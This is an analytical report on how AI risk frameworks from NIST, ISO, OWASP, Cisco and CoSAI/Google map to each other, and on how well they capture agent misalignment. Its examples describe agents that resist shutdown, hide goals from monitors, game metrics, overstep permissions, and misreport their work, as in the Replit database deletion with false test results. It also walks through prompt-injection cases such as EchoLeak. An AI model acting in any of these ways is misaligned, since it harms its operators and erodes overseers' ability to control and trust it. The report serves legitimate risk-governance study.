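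Under a loose rule that counts any link as coverage, ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 each cover 100% of the AI RMF, and 42005 covers 58%. The 42005 table is arguably the most informative of the three, because a company can use its dashes to see where it needs another source.

### GOVERN 1.7: retiring a system safely

The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 on NIST's site gives bare pairs, with no relation types or reasons. Most of its links lead to Annex B of the standard, which contains guidance on carrying out the controls in Annex A. It has one row for retiring AI systems:

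| NIST entry | ISO/IEC 42001 clause |
|---|---|
| GOVERN 1.7: processes for decommissioning and phasing out AI systems safely, without increasing risks or making the organisation less trustworthy | B.6.2.6: AI system operation and monitoring |

The link preserves the idea that someone monitors the system while it runs. Monitoring may show that the invoice agent has become unreliable and should be retired. If monitoring continues past the retirement date, it may also show that the agent is still making payments.

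The link leaves out the work of retiring the agent. Someone has to cancel the agent's access to the bank account, delete its scheduled tasks, find any copies and arrange another way to pay suppliers. A company could monitor an agent perfectly and do none of this. The gap matters more if an agent resists shutdown, since it could use a forgotten copy or password to keep running.

NIST's supportive style would describe this pair better than a link that doesn't specify how the two are related. The mapper could record that monitoring is one of several things that help an organisation retire a system safely. In a set theory mapping, the two would intersect only weakly, if at all.

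### MANAGE 2.4: switching a system off

MANAGE 2.4 has four links in the same crosswalk:

| ISO/IEC 42001 clause | What it could contribute to switching a system off |
|---|---|
| B.9.4: Intended use of the AI system | The standard for judging whether the system has gone wrong |
| B.8.2: System documentation and information for users | Instructions for users on how to stop it |
| B.6.2.7: AI system technical documentation | A description of how the off switch works |
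| B.6.1.3: Processes for responsible design and development of AI systems | A requirement to build an off switch in the first place |

Together, the four clauses preserve much of the meaning, especially the reference to intended use. They omit the requirement that the mechanisms be "in place and applied", since three of them concern documents or design processes and the fourth defines what the system is for. A company could document an off switch thoroughly without ever testing it.

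Other clauses in the table would fit MANAGE 2.4 better. MANAGE 2.4 also calls for people to know their responsibilities, but it is not linked to the clause on AI roles and responsibilities. Somebody must notice that the system has departed from its intended use, but MANAGE 2.4 is not linked to B.6.2.6, on operation and monitoring. The clause on nonconformity and corrective action is linked only to MANAGE 2.3, which deals with previously unknown risks.

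The crosswalk links MAP 3.5, on human oversight, to B.6.1.3, B.6.2.7 and B.8.2. These are three of the four clauses it links to MANAGE 2.4, on being able to stop a system. The crosswalk therefore hardly distinguishes between the two, and an auditor who relied on it might accept the same documents as evidence of both.

The Secure Controls Framework's table, by contrast, rates one control as "equal" to MANAGE 2.4. None of the four ISO clauses could plausibly receive that rating.

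Users should also check the clause numbers, because the mappers worked from the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, not the published standard, and the table contains errors. For example, B.2.2 is labeled "AI policy" in several rows but "Customers" in another, and GOVERN 5.2 appears twice with different links.

### A unified taxonomy without goal conflict

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) tries to reconcile the AI RMF with ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. It objects that ordinary crosswalks make the three look interchangeable, even though the Act is binding law, the ISO standard is one that organisations can be certified against, and the NIST framework is voluntary guidance. The Act also regulates particular systems and the companies responsible for them, while the ISO standard concerns how an organisation manages AI. A company with an ISO certificate may therefore still have a system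 that breaks the law.

The three also use different methods to assess risk. A credit-scoring system is high-risk under the Act because the Act lists that use, even if a company following NIST's approach measures only a modest risk. Dhiman recommends recording the assessments separately instead of averaging them.

The resulting taxonomy compares the documents in five layers: purpose, what they govern, how they assess risk, their controls, and the evidence they produce. The controls fall into eight domains:

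- accountability and organisational governance
- risk and impact assessment
- data governance and quality
- transparency, documentation and records
- human oversight and autonomy
- robustness, accuracy and security
- monitoring over the system's life
- suppliers, third parties and general-purpose AI

None of these is for goal conflict. In the paper, the phrase "conceptual misalignment" refers to frameworks that use different vocabularies for risk.

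The nearest domain is human oversight and autonomy. In Dhiman's example of a system that sorts medical scans by urgency, the radiologist must remain the decision-maker. This limits the harm a misaligned system can do, provided the radiologist can tell when its ranking is wrong, but it does not require anyone to determine the system's objective.

Dhiman cites GOVERN and "human-AI configuration" for NIST's contribution to this domain. NIST had removed mis-specified goals and deceptive behaviour from the latter entry. If it had kept the draft wording, goal conflict could have entered the unified taxonomy through that entry. A company can still record goal conflict under risk and impact assessment, but nothing in the eight domains would prompt it to. Dhiman acknowledges that all three documents only partially address general-purpose AI and agents, and has not yet tested the taxonomy in a real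 organisation.

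## OWASP's lists for language models and agents

NIST removed mis-specified goals and deceptive behaviour from its Profile, whereas OWASP expanded its coverage of misalignment. OWASP's top-ten list for language models had no entry for misalignment in 2024, but the last entry in its December 2025 list for AI agents is "Rogue Agents", which covers harmful behaviour with or without an attacker. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps the entries in these lists to other frameworks. The links shared by all the agent entries are to impact assessment and human oversight, neither of which gives a security team a way to determine an agent's goals.

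### Who compiles the lists

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation known for ranked lists of software flaws. The rankings help developers and security staff decide what to fix first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Its GenAI Security Project writes the lists for AI. The project had more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn in September 2026, according to OWASP (2026).

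OWASP (2025) says its project covers the "security and safety risks" of generative AI, so misalignment is within its scope. The project's list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026, is more modest. OWASP (2025) presents it as a selection of the most critical security risks and a "clear starting point" for people who build and defend agents. The list can serve that purpose without an entry for every alignment concept, so it is fairer to judge it by whether a security team can tell what each entry covers and what to do about it.

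More than 100 experts and practitioners worked on the agent list. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) names reviewers from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, among others, and says the group designed the entries in response to real incidents.

OWASP (2026) combined a vote with incident data to rank the entries in the third edition of its language model list, released in August. The vote counted for three quarters of each entry's rank and the data for one quarter, according to the security company ReversingLabs. The project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override the judgment of practitioners. The vote also matters for risks like scheming, because incident data include only what somebody noticed and so miss any model that successfully deceives its operators. Voters can rank a risk highly even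 when it has relatively few recorded incidents, as they did when they put prompt injection first.

### Excessive Agency

"Excessive Agency" is the oldest of the three entries that bear on alignment. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as a vulnerability that lets a language model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs cause damaging actions, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The three root causes OWASP names are giving the system more functions than it needs, more permissions than it needs, or too much freedom to act without approval.

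In OWASP's example, a company gives an assistant access to a mailbox so that it can summarise incoming messages. The plugin the company chooses can also send messages. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions that make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. A plugin that could only read messages would have prevented this.

The definition does not require an attacker. Of the two common kinds of trigger OWASP lists, prompt injection involves malice, but hallucination may come from a harmless, badly written prompt or a weak model. Neither describes a capable model that pursues an aim its developers did not intend, but the words "regardless of what is causing" are broad enough to include one. Misalignment is therefore a possible cause in this entry, with the excess power as the vulnerability and the damage as the effect.

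Many of OWASP's safeguards work without anyone knowing the cause:

| Safeguard | Use against a misaligned agent |
|---|---|
| Remove tools and permissions the agent does not need | Works whatever the agent is aiming for |
| Have the connected system check each request, instead of letting the model decide what it may do | Works as long as the agent cannot change the check |
| Require a person to approve high-impact actions | Works if the person does not depend on the agent's own account of the action |
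| Clean up inputs and outputs | Helps little, since there may be no malicious input to find |

An agent with limited permissions can still do harm through the job it was given. If the mailbox assistant is misaligned, read-only access will stop it from sending messages but not from writing misleading summaries.

Mapping OWASP's Excessive Agency entry to an older catalogue can lose its cause-neutral wording. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) links the entry to "Unauthorized Action and Privilege Escalation" and to two entries in CWE, MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses: missing authorisation (CWE-862) and missing authentication for a critical function (CWE-306). An agent with a valid login and official permission to delete every file has neither weakness, yet its agency is clearly excessive. Singh and colleagues found no CWE counterpart for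 "Misinformation", because it comes from the way models generate text and not from a flaw in the software's implementation. Reward hacking would probably remain unmapped for the same reason.

The entry's number also changes between editions. Excessive Agency was LLM08 in an earlier edition (OWASP's *LLM08*) and LLM06 in 2025, and it is third in the 2026 edition. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists unbounded consumption, meaning runaway use of computing resources, sixth for 2026. As with MIT's renumbered subdomains, a mapper needs to record the edition along with the number.

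### Misaligned and deceptive behaviours

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide for people who build and defend agents, comes closer to the alignment concepts. Version 1.1, from December 2025, lists 17 threats, including T7, "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors", which OWASP defines twice.

According to the guide's summary table, the threat arises when agents develop misaligned strategies "without direct malicious input". An agent may misinterpret a goal or use deceptive reasoning to achieve it. OWASP separates this from hallucination because it attributes the behaviour to advanced reasoning rather than random error.

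Five pages later, the same threat is defined as occurring "when attackers exploit prompt injection vulnerabilities or AI's tendency to bypass constraints". This second definition treats misaligned behaviour as the effect of an attack and the model's tendency to bypass constraints as a weakness that the attacker exploits.

The guide's five scenarios for T7 fit the first definition much better:

| Scenario | Nearest alignment concept |
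|---|---|
| A trading agent makes unauthorised trades or orders restricted materials to reach its profit targets | Specification gaming |
| An agent changes its own availability targets so that it will not be shut down | Resistance to shutdown |
| An agent gets a person to solve a test meant to keep bots out by pretending to have impaired vision | Deception |
| A military drone in a simulation treats an order to abort as an obstacle, with lethal results | Loss of control |
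| An agent trades illegally on inside information about a merger | Misalignment |

None of the five scenarios involves an attacker, whereas all five for the neighbouring threat T6, "Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation", include an attacker or malicious content. The drone scenario is weak evidence because OWASP writes only that it "reportedly" happened, and the US Air Force colonel who told the story in 2023 later called it a thought experiment.

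The second definition may come from the guide's method. OWASP describes threat modelling as analysing a system "from an adversarial perspective", and most of the other 16 threats involve an adversary. The mapping of T7 depends on which definition is used. Under the first, T7 intersects with MIT's subdomain 7.1, on goal conflict, which is a better match than any ATLAS tactic. Under the second, T7 is mostly another entry about prompt injection.

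The safeguards for T7 include training models to refuse harmful tasks, requiring human confirmation for risky actions and checking whether an agent's outputs are consistent with its expected reasoning. The training is mainly the model developer's job, because a company that rents a model can add confirmations and logs but may be unable to retrain it. OWASP concedes that the threat "is at an early stage" and refers to work by Anthropic and OpenAI.

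The guide also has an entry called "Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems" (T13). It covers malicious or compromised agents that abuse the trust of other agents, and OWASP traces them to adversaries or compromised components. This leaves out agents that become misaligned in training, so matching T13 to the tenth entry of the Top 10 by name would lose the tenth entry's coverage of misalignment.

### Rogue Agents

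That tenth entry, ASI10, is called "Rogue Agents". It is separate from "Rogue Actions", a risk in the framework from the industry coalition CoSAI. In the launch post for the list, Sotiropoulos and colleagues associate ASI10 with agents that show "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action".

Security companies have summarised the entry for their customers as one that does not require an attacker. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* explains that the entry concerns the loss of "behavioral integrity" once an agent begins to diverge, not the intrusion that may have started it. Prompt injection or a tampered component can set off the divergence. Snyk likewise defines the vulnerability by what happens after the system can no longer rely on the agent to follow its declared goals and constraints.

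The entries thus give misalignment different roles:

| Entry | Role of misalignment | Attacker required? |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive Agency (LLM06:2025) | A possible cause, not named | No |
| T7, summary table | The threat itself | No |
| T7, detailed description | The effect of an attack, or a weakness that attackers use | Yes |
| Rogue Agents (ASI10) | The vulnerability itself | No |

Calling misalignment a vulnerability stretches the usual meaning of the word. Lin and colleagues treat a vulnerability as something an adversary can exploit, but a rogue agent can do damage without anybody exploiting it. The wider use is practical because it puts misalignment on a list that security teams already work through. It also partly does what Trend Micro proposed in 2024, because ASI10 covers both attacks and accidents, though it does not record which occurred.

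TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes rogue agents as "compromised or misaligned", while Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes them as "compromised or malicious". The difference matters for alignment because an agent that misunderstood its objective is misaligned but not malicious, at least in the ordinary sense, so someone working from the second summary might leave it out.

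OWASP has also classified one incident in two incompatible ways. In 2025 a coding agent from the software platform Replit deleted a real database and produced false test results that hid the failure. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use this as their example of ASI10. The threat guide, which OWASP updated for the same launch, lists it under supply chain attacks, in which adversaries compromise components such as plugins or updates. But OWASP mentions no adversary when it explains the incident, and attributes it to poor separation between test and production systems, tools that ran outside a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) and unvalidated prompts.

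The choice of entry affects what a company does next. The guide's safeguards against supply chain attacks include running agents in a sandbox, which might have saved the database, and digitally signing components, which would not have. Neither safeguard addresses the false test results, which T7 covers better than the supply chain entry does.

### An agent that games its objective

The first entry in the agent list, ASI01, is "Agent Goal Hijack". Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, in which an outsider used hidden prompts to give AI assistants a new goal and make them leak data.

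The boundary is harder to draw when an agent goes wrong without outside influence. For example, an agent told to cut a company's cloud storage costs might do so by deleting the backups. This is specification gaming, and Aikido, another security company, includes "cost optimizers deleting backups" among its examples of ASI10.

| Case | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) | Rogue Agents (ASI10) |
|---|---|---|
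| Hidden text in an email makes an agent forward a file, after which it behaves normally | Yes | No |
| The agent keeps forwarding files long after that email | Yes, for the start | Yes, for what follows |
| A storage agent deletes backups to cut costs | No, since no outsider changed its goal | Yes |
| A model hides a goal that it acquired in training | No, unless someone planted the goal | Yes, as scheming |

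The storage agent belongs in ASI10, but not under every reading of the entry. If the company declared only the goal of cutting costs and never wrote down that the backups must stay, the agent has broken no declared goal or constraint, so Snyk's wording would exclude it. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI10 Explained* instead compares the agent's behaviour with the operator's "actual intent" and explicitly includes reward hacking and specification gaming. This reading is better because an agent that games its objective always satisfies the objective as written.

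The last row has a different problem. PointGuard AI lists scheming among the common patterns of ASI10, but a model that had a hidden goal from the start never drifts away from good behaviour. A team that monitors for changes would treat the agent's first weeks as normal and compare its later behaviour with them. If the agent was already hiding its goal in those weeks, the comparison would show no change.

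A team that investigates the lost backups should also record Excessive Agency if the agent had a delete permission it did not need or could delete the backups without approval. The team can fix that problem the same day, for example by removing the permission. Investigating ASI10 takes longer, because the team has to work out why the agent treated the backups as waste and whether it will find some other harmful way to save money.

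### The crosswalk of September 2026

The crosswalk, dated September 1, 2026, maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to 25 frameworks. OWASP intends it to help organisations see which controls address a given risk, find gaps in their coverage and turn OWASP's guidance into security and compliance programmes. The mappings are not meant to imply that the documents are equivalent.

In April 2026 the project had 41 entries and covered 20 frameworks, according to Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk*. Ten entries came from the 2025 language model list, ten from the agent list and 21 from a list of data security risks. By September the project had added ten more entries, as many as another top-ten list would contain.

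Each file in the crosswalk covers one list and one framework, and is meant to show which of the framework's controls address each vulnerability. Under the NIST method, this would be a supportive mapping. However, some of the frameworks, including ATLAS, are not control catalogues. MAESTRO, a threat-modelling method from the Cloud Security Alliance, divides an AI system into seven layers. Guilherme Junior points out that the MAESTRO files show where a risk originates, unlike the files that map risks to controls.

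GenAI Security Crosswalk's *Security Policy* lets people report an inaccurate mapping as a security problem, for example if it cites the wrong article of the EU AI Act. This makes sense because companies may use the crosswalk to decide which safeguards to install.

### ASI10 in four frameworks

Guilherme Junior notes the main feature of each file for the agent list. Two of these features apply to every entry, and so to ASI10. The other two describe the approach of the file as a whole:

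| Framework | Main feature of the agent file | What the linked material addresses | Value for the deleted backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Chains of techniques against agents | The steps of an attack | Little, because nobody attacked |
| NIST AI RMF | Policy on autonomy, anchored in GOVERN 1.7 | Retiring AI systems safely | Some, once the company decides to withdraw the agent |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Control A.5.2, for every entry | A process for assessing an AI system's impact | Some, if the assessment considers the loss of backups |
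| EU AI Act | Article 14, for every entry | Human oversight of high-risk systems | Some, if a person notices in time |

The ATLAS link can work for a rogue agent that an attacker created, because a chain of techniques can describe how a prompt injection led to stolen data. If the agent became misaligned without an attacker, the chain has no first step.

GOVERN 1.7 is an odd match for a policy on autonomy because it covers phasing out systems, not how much freedom they should have. It could help the company retire the storage agent safely, but MANAGE 2.4, which covers switching systems off, would be a better match for ASI10.

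Control A.5.2 calls for a process, but the results depend on the questions people ask. An assessor would probably protect the backups after asking what would happen if the agent deleted the wrong files, but might not think of them after asking only whether the agent could harm customers.

Article 14 is the strongest of the four for loss of control, because it requires that people can intervene in a high-risk system or stop it. But a tool that trims storage costs would not usually count as high-risk, so the Act would not require oversight of it. In April, Guilherme Junior advised readers to comply by August 2026, but an amendment in force since July has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported.

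Links that all ten entries share also do little to distinguish the entries. If Article 14 applies equally to a rogue agent, a poisoned memory and an insecure message between two agents, a team can learn from the link that oversight is useful, but not what the overseer should look for in each case.

The description also doesn't say how strong any link is. According to Guilherme Junior, users can generate reports with a coverage matrix, notes on each control and a list of priorities. The description mentions no relation such as "equal" or "broader", and no score like those of the Secure Controls Framework. The numbers it highlights are about severity. Across the ten agent entries, removing human oversight raises the severity score by 1.79 points on average and moves seven entries from "High" to "Critical". This supports keeping human oversight, but it doesn't show how well any control works,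 and an agent that deceives its overseer would remove some of the benefit.

The online scoring tool makes it easy to overestimate coverage. A user selects the frameworks that a company follows and sees the remaining gaps within a minute. The lowest grade of evidence, "Self-Assessed", requires only ticked boxes. The highest, "Tool-Validated", required evidence for at least 20 of the 41 entries at the time, so a company could earn it without testing ASI10. Guilherme Junior's list of automated tests by entry includes tests for ASI01, ASI05 and ASI06 but none for ASI10, although the project counts more tests than the list contains.

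The material closest to resistance to shutdown is in the mapping of the agent list to ISA/IEC 62443, a set of security standards for industrial control systems. This mapping includes the design of a kill switch. Engineers in factories and power plants have long needed ways to stop a machine whatever its controller does. An office team that reads only the NIST and ISO files could easily miss this material.

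OWASP's site has a second crosswalk, between the agent list and AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. It maps in both directions and comes with a gap analysis. OWASP reports eight priority areas where AIUC-1 may need new or expanded requirements, particularly on identifying agents and containing them while they run. Containment would matter for the storage agent whether an attacker had hijacked it or it had simply found a shortcut to its target.

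## Cisco's and CoSAI's combined frameworks

The network equipment company Cisco and the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, have each tried to cover safety and security in one scheme. The first version of Cisco's framework, from December 2025, had a safety part that listed harmful content but no entry for agents that go wrong without an attacker. Cisco added one about nine months later. CoSAI built its Risk Map from Google's list of security risks, which includes "Rogue Actions", an entry for unwanted behaviour by agents, whether or not an attacker is involved.

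### Cisco's definitions and levels

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines AI safety as helping to ensure that systems "behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently, and in alignment with human values". This definition covers misalignment. The report defines AI security as ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity.

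Chang and colleagues added accountability to the traditional goals of security because agents now act with people's permissions, so the agents' actions must remain transparent, auditable and controllable. Loss of control is therefore at least partly a security problem under Cisco's definitions, whereas the MIT repository puts it under AI system safety.

The framework has four levels:

| Level | Number | What it describes | Example |
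|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 19 | What an attacker wants | Masquerading, obfuscation or impersonation |
| Technique | 40 | How the attacker gets it | The same name, since this objective has only one technique |
| Subtechnique | 112 | A variant of the technique | Posing as a trusted agent or service |
| Procedure | Not counted | The exact steps and tools | Registering a malicious tool under the name of a real database tool, so that agents send it their queries |

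Cisco's *The New Baseline for AI Security* recommends that executives use its objectives, security leaders its techniques and engineers its subtechniques. Each technique belongs to one objective, even if it serves several. "Detection Evasion", for example, is listed under supply chain compromise, although Chang and colleagues note that it helps attackers with nearly every other objective.

### What "safety" covers

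The safety part of the framework has 25 categories of content that users might enter or a model might produce:

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and hacking (2) | Malware and exploits; cyber abuse |
| Safety harms and toxicity (16) | Violence; terrorism; weapons; non-violent crime; self-harm; cruelty to animals; abuse of children; sexual content; hate speech; harassment; profanity; social division; disinformation; scams and deception; damage to people's finances; damage to the environment |
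| Integrity compromise (4) | Hallucinations and misinformation; unauthorised financial, legal or medical advice |
| Intellectual property (2) | Infringement; confidential data |
| Privacy (1) | Personal, health or payment card data |

None of these covers a system with aims of its own. Chang and colleagues also compare their framework with ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, OWASP's lists and guidelines from AI companies. They use seven criteria and rate their own framework "Yes" on all seven. They call the safety criterion "content safety", and none of the criteria covers misalignment, so a framework could meet all seven without mentioning it.

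In the numbered list, all 25 categories are subtechniques of one technique, "Harmful Content". This classifies hallucinations under an attacker's objective, although Chang and colleagues acknowledge that harmful output does not always result from an attack.

Several other entries sound like alignment concepts, but their place in the list ties them to attackers or to content:

| Cisco entry, December 2025 | Similar concept | Difference |
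|---|---|---|
| Goal Manipulation | Goal conflict | It is a way to hijack a system's goal from outside |
| Reinforcement Signal Corruption | Reward hacking | Someone poisons the training feedback, whereas a model can game feedback that nobody touched |
| Environment-Aware Evasion | Scheming during a test | It is a way for an attacker to avoid defences |
| Scams and Deception | Deception | It concerns content that cheats people, not a system's false account of its own actions |
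| Rogue Agent Introduction | Loss of control | An attacker brings in the agent |

A program that matched these entries by name would pair five alignment concepts with counterparts that are wrong or far too broad. It would find no counterpart for resistance to shutdown.

### Cisco's links to other documents

Cisco's *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* page presents the taxonomy and lists mappings to ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, and OWASP's lists for language models and agents. Such mappings can go wrong. An earlier version of the taxonomy, Cisco's *AI Security and Safety Taxonomy*, maps all 12 rows with the risk type "Safety", from hate speech to financial harm, to "Prompt Injection" in OWASP's list and to some form of "External Harms" in ATLAS.

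Prompt injection can make a chatbot swear at a customer, but so can poor training. The link therefore equates the harm with one of its possible causes. It also conflicts with the page's definition of AI safety, which concerns the unintended consequences of an application. A company that followed the link would install defences against prompt injection but might never test how its chatbot answers ordinary questions.

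Chang and colleagues also relate their framework to laws. They treat Goal Hijacking as an AI-specific example of illegal access, data interference and system interference under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. They describe an attacker who "coerces misalignment of a model", so misalignment here results from a crime. An agent that developed a bad goal in training would do similar damage, but there might be no criminal to prosecute.

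Some of the objective numbers that Chang and colleagues cite don't match their appendix, so a reader who goes by number would look up the wrong attacks. For the EU AI Act's article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, they cite "System Manipulation (OB-005)", but the appendix lists OB-005 as "Persistence" and has no objective named "System Manipulation". They also number "data theft" as OB-002, which the appendix assigns to jailbreaks.

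### The 2026 update

Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* introduces version 2 of the taxonomy, which has a new objective called "Agentic Autonomy Failures". It contains eight subtechniques, grouped under three techniques:

| Technique | What the agent does | Nearest alignment concept |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive Agency | Exceeds its authority, for example by skipping an approval or using a tool outside its task | Misalignment |
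| Goal Drift | Adds unauthorised work, substitutes another goal, or erodes its own constraints and stop conditions | Goal conflict, and resistance to shutdown in part |
| Reward Hacking | Games a metric, works around a check on its work or takes a forbidden shortcut | Specification gaming |

Version 2 of the taxonomy improves on the first by including "Reward Hacking." Suppose a company judges a customer service agent by the number of open complaints, and the agent closes them all without answering. The first version had no suitable entry for this failure. A content filter wouldn't detect it either, because the agent's messages are polite. Cisco expects that failures of this kind will often not trigger a content safety filter.

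The name "Excessive Agency" can mislead mappers because Cisco and OWASP define it differently. OWASP's entry covers a system that has more functions, permissions or freedom than it needs, while Cisco's covers an agent that oversteps the limits it was given. A mailbox assistant that could delete every message but never does has excessive agency only in OWASP's sense. If an agent with minimal permissions finds an administrator's password and uses it, Cisco's entry clearly applies, but OWASP's may not. "Intersects with" would be a better label for this pair than "equal".

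Cisco separates Goal Drift from Goal Hijacking by looking for an external instruction. If a user, attacker, tool response or poisoned document gave the agent its new direction, the case counts as hijacking. If there is no "identifiable" instruction, it counts as drift. Cisco reasonably separates the two because they call for different defences. But an agent might act on a malicious web page it read weeks earlier, after the company has deleted the logs. Investigators would find no instruction and record drift, so a count of Goal Drift cases could include untraced attacks.

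Goal Drift, like OWASP's Rogue Agents, is an awkward fit for a model that learned a hidden goal in training, because such a model never drifts.

None of the three techniques is specifically about deception. Cisco's example of Excessive Agency appears to be the Replit incident, in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything, then wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible. Cisco's classification fits the deletion well but leaves out the false report. The agent may have been mistaken rather than deceptive, but an entry for deception would prompt an investigator to check.

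To make the categories easier to apply, Cisco wrote detailed specifications, which it calls "constitutions", that define each category's scope and give examples of what falls inside and outside it. A language model then applies them to an agent's whole course of action instead of to a single message. The specifications excuse a brief deviation if the agent corrects it without help, but not if a user has to step in. Restoring a deleted database may remove the label for the bad outcome, but the breach of authority is still recorded. This approach handles accidents and near misses sensibly, but it would be less effective against a scheming agent that gave the reviewing model nothing suspicious to read.

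Version 2 also reuses old numbers, which can cause errors in existing crosswalks. Cisco merged jailbreaks into Goal Hijacking and gave their old number, OB-002, to Agentic Autonomy Failures. AITech-2.1 used to mean "Jailbreak" and now means "Excessive Agency". An old crosswalk that stored only the number would label a user's attack as an agent's own failure.

### CoSAI's Risk Map

CoSAI is a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open. CoSAI says its governing board has one co-chair from Google and one from Cisco, so the organisations behind the two frameworks overlap. Google donated the data for the Risk Map in September 2025, according to CoSAI's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025). CoSAI continues to develop the map, which it presents as a way to identify, analyse and mitigate security risks in AI systems.

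Google's original *SAIF Risk Map* connects three kinds of entry: components (the parts of an AI system), risks (what can go wrong in them) and controls (safeguards). For each risk, it shows where the risk enters the system, where it becomes visible and where someone can reduce it. For example, model theft becomes possible when storage or serving systems are poorly protected. The risk becomes visible when attackers target those systems, and hardening them reduces it.

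Google's *Focus on Agents* divides an agent into four main components:

- The application and perception component collects instructions and other information, and has to tell a user's commands from untrusted text.
- The reasoning core turns a goal into a plan.
- Orchestration connects the agent to its memory, tools, reference material and any auxiliary models.
- Response rendering displays the result to the user.

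These components make it possible to trace an unwanted action to its source. If a customer service agent closes complaints without answering them, the fault may lie in the reasoning core's plan, a misleading tool description or a false entry in memory. A list of harmful content would not help locate the fault, because it describes only the agent's final output.

### What counts as a rogue action

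Google's *Risks* describes 15 risks, most of which involve an attacker. One of them, Rogue Actions, covers unintended actions by an agent, "whether accidental or malicious". Malicious ones result from attacks such as prompt injection or poisoned data. In one of Google's examples, an attacker hides a rule in a calendar invitation, and the agent later opens the front door when the user says an unrelated word. Accidental ones can come from mistakes in planning, reasoning or sensing the environment, and the extension for agents adds that people sometimes call this risk "misalignment". In Google's example, an agent emails the wrong Mike and reveals private data.

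This is a narrow idea of misalignment. The agent that emailed the wrong Mike made a mistake while trying to do its job, but an agent pursuing a goal of its own may make no mistake in its planning or its choice of recipient. Rogue Actions can still include this agent's behaviour, since the developer did not intend it, but Google's list of accidental causes would not lead anyone to look for a conflicting goal.

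The controls have the same limitation. Google links Rogue Actions to three controls designed for agents:

| Control | What it requires | Use against an agent with its own goal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent permissions | As few tools and actions as the task allows | Limits the damage, whatever the goal |
| Agent user control | User approval before the agent alters data or acts for the user | Works if the user understands the request and the agent describes it honestly |
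| Agent observability | Logs of actions, tool use and reasoning | Helps to expose the goal if the logged reasoning is accurate |

Google assigns these controls to "model consumers", the companies that build products with a model, and does not list "model creators", who train models, among those who can mitigate Rogue Actions. This makes sense in the wrong Mike case, because a confirmation screen would probably have caught the error. But if training produced the bad goal, the model's creator is in the best position to correct it. Google expects everyone to apply general assurance and governance controls to all risks, so creators still have some responsibility, but the entry lists no specific task for them.

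### Rogue Actions in ATLAS, the AI RMF and OWASP

Because Rogue Actions combines accidents and attacks, it is broader than most of its possible counterparts. Going by Google's wording, these are the nearest, though CoSAI's own links may differ:

| Framework | Nearest entry | Accidental actions | Malicious actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Prompt injection and other attack techniques | No counterpart, since there is no adversary | Good fit |
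| NIST AI RMF | MANAGE 2.4, on switching systems off | Fits once somebody notices the problem | Fits in the same way |
| OWASP, language models | Excessive Agency | Makes the damage worse | Makes the damage worse |
| OWASP, agents | Rogue Agents | Fits only if the agent continues to diverge | Fits what follows an attack |

The ATLAS link is the riskiest to record without stating how the two entries relate, because all of Rogue Actions would look covered when only the malicious part is. The link to Excessive Agency needs to show cause or contribution, because Google treats unnecessary power as increasing the risk and damage of a rogue action, not as the rogue action itself. Rogue Agents has the most similar name, but Rogue Actions also includes isolated mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong person, that don't make an agent rogue.

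### Rogue Actions in STRIDE

STRIDE is an older scheme that engineers at Microsoft devised for finding threats to software. Its name comes from the initials of six kinds of attack, and different rogue actions resemble different ones:

| STRIDE category | Usual meaning | Rogue action that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | An agent signs a request with an employee's name |
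| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | An agent edits the test that checks its work |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | An agent deletes the log of what it did |
| Information disclosure | Revealing secrets | An agent emails the wrong Mike |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | An agent deletes a live database |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that nobody granted | An agent widens its own permissions |

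Elevation of privilege is the most natural single category for all of Rogue Actions, because an attacker who hijacks an agent can use its permissions, and an agent that exceeds its authority takes powers it should not have. Choosing this category implies that the problem is a failure of authorisation, which points a security team toward stricter permissions.

That diagnosis is often wrong. The agent that emailed the wrong Mike had permission to send email, and the customer service agent had permission to close complaints, so neither gained any power. The cause was a mistake in one case and a badly chosen measure of success in the other, and STRIDE has no category for either. Mapping each incident separately would be more accurate, but it would still record only what the agent did to the system. If two agents deleted the same log, both deletions would count as repudiation, even if one agent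 was tidying up and the other was hiding what it had done.

### A separate safety list or a shared entry

Cisco originally added a list of harmful content to a list of attacks. This works well for a team that filters a chatbot's output, because categories such as "hate speech" and "self-harm" are specific enough to look for. Testers can also combine the two lists, as Chang and colleagues suggest, by checking whether each kind of jailbreak can produce each kind of content. But the content list covers much less than Cisco's own definition of "safety", and a company could check every item on it without testing what goals its agents pursue.

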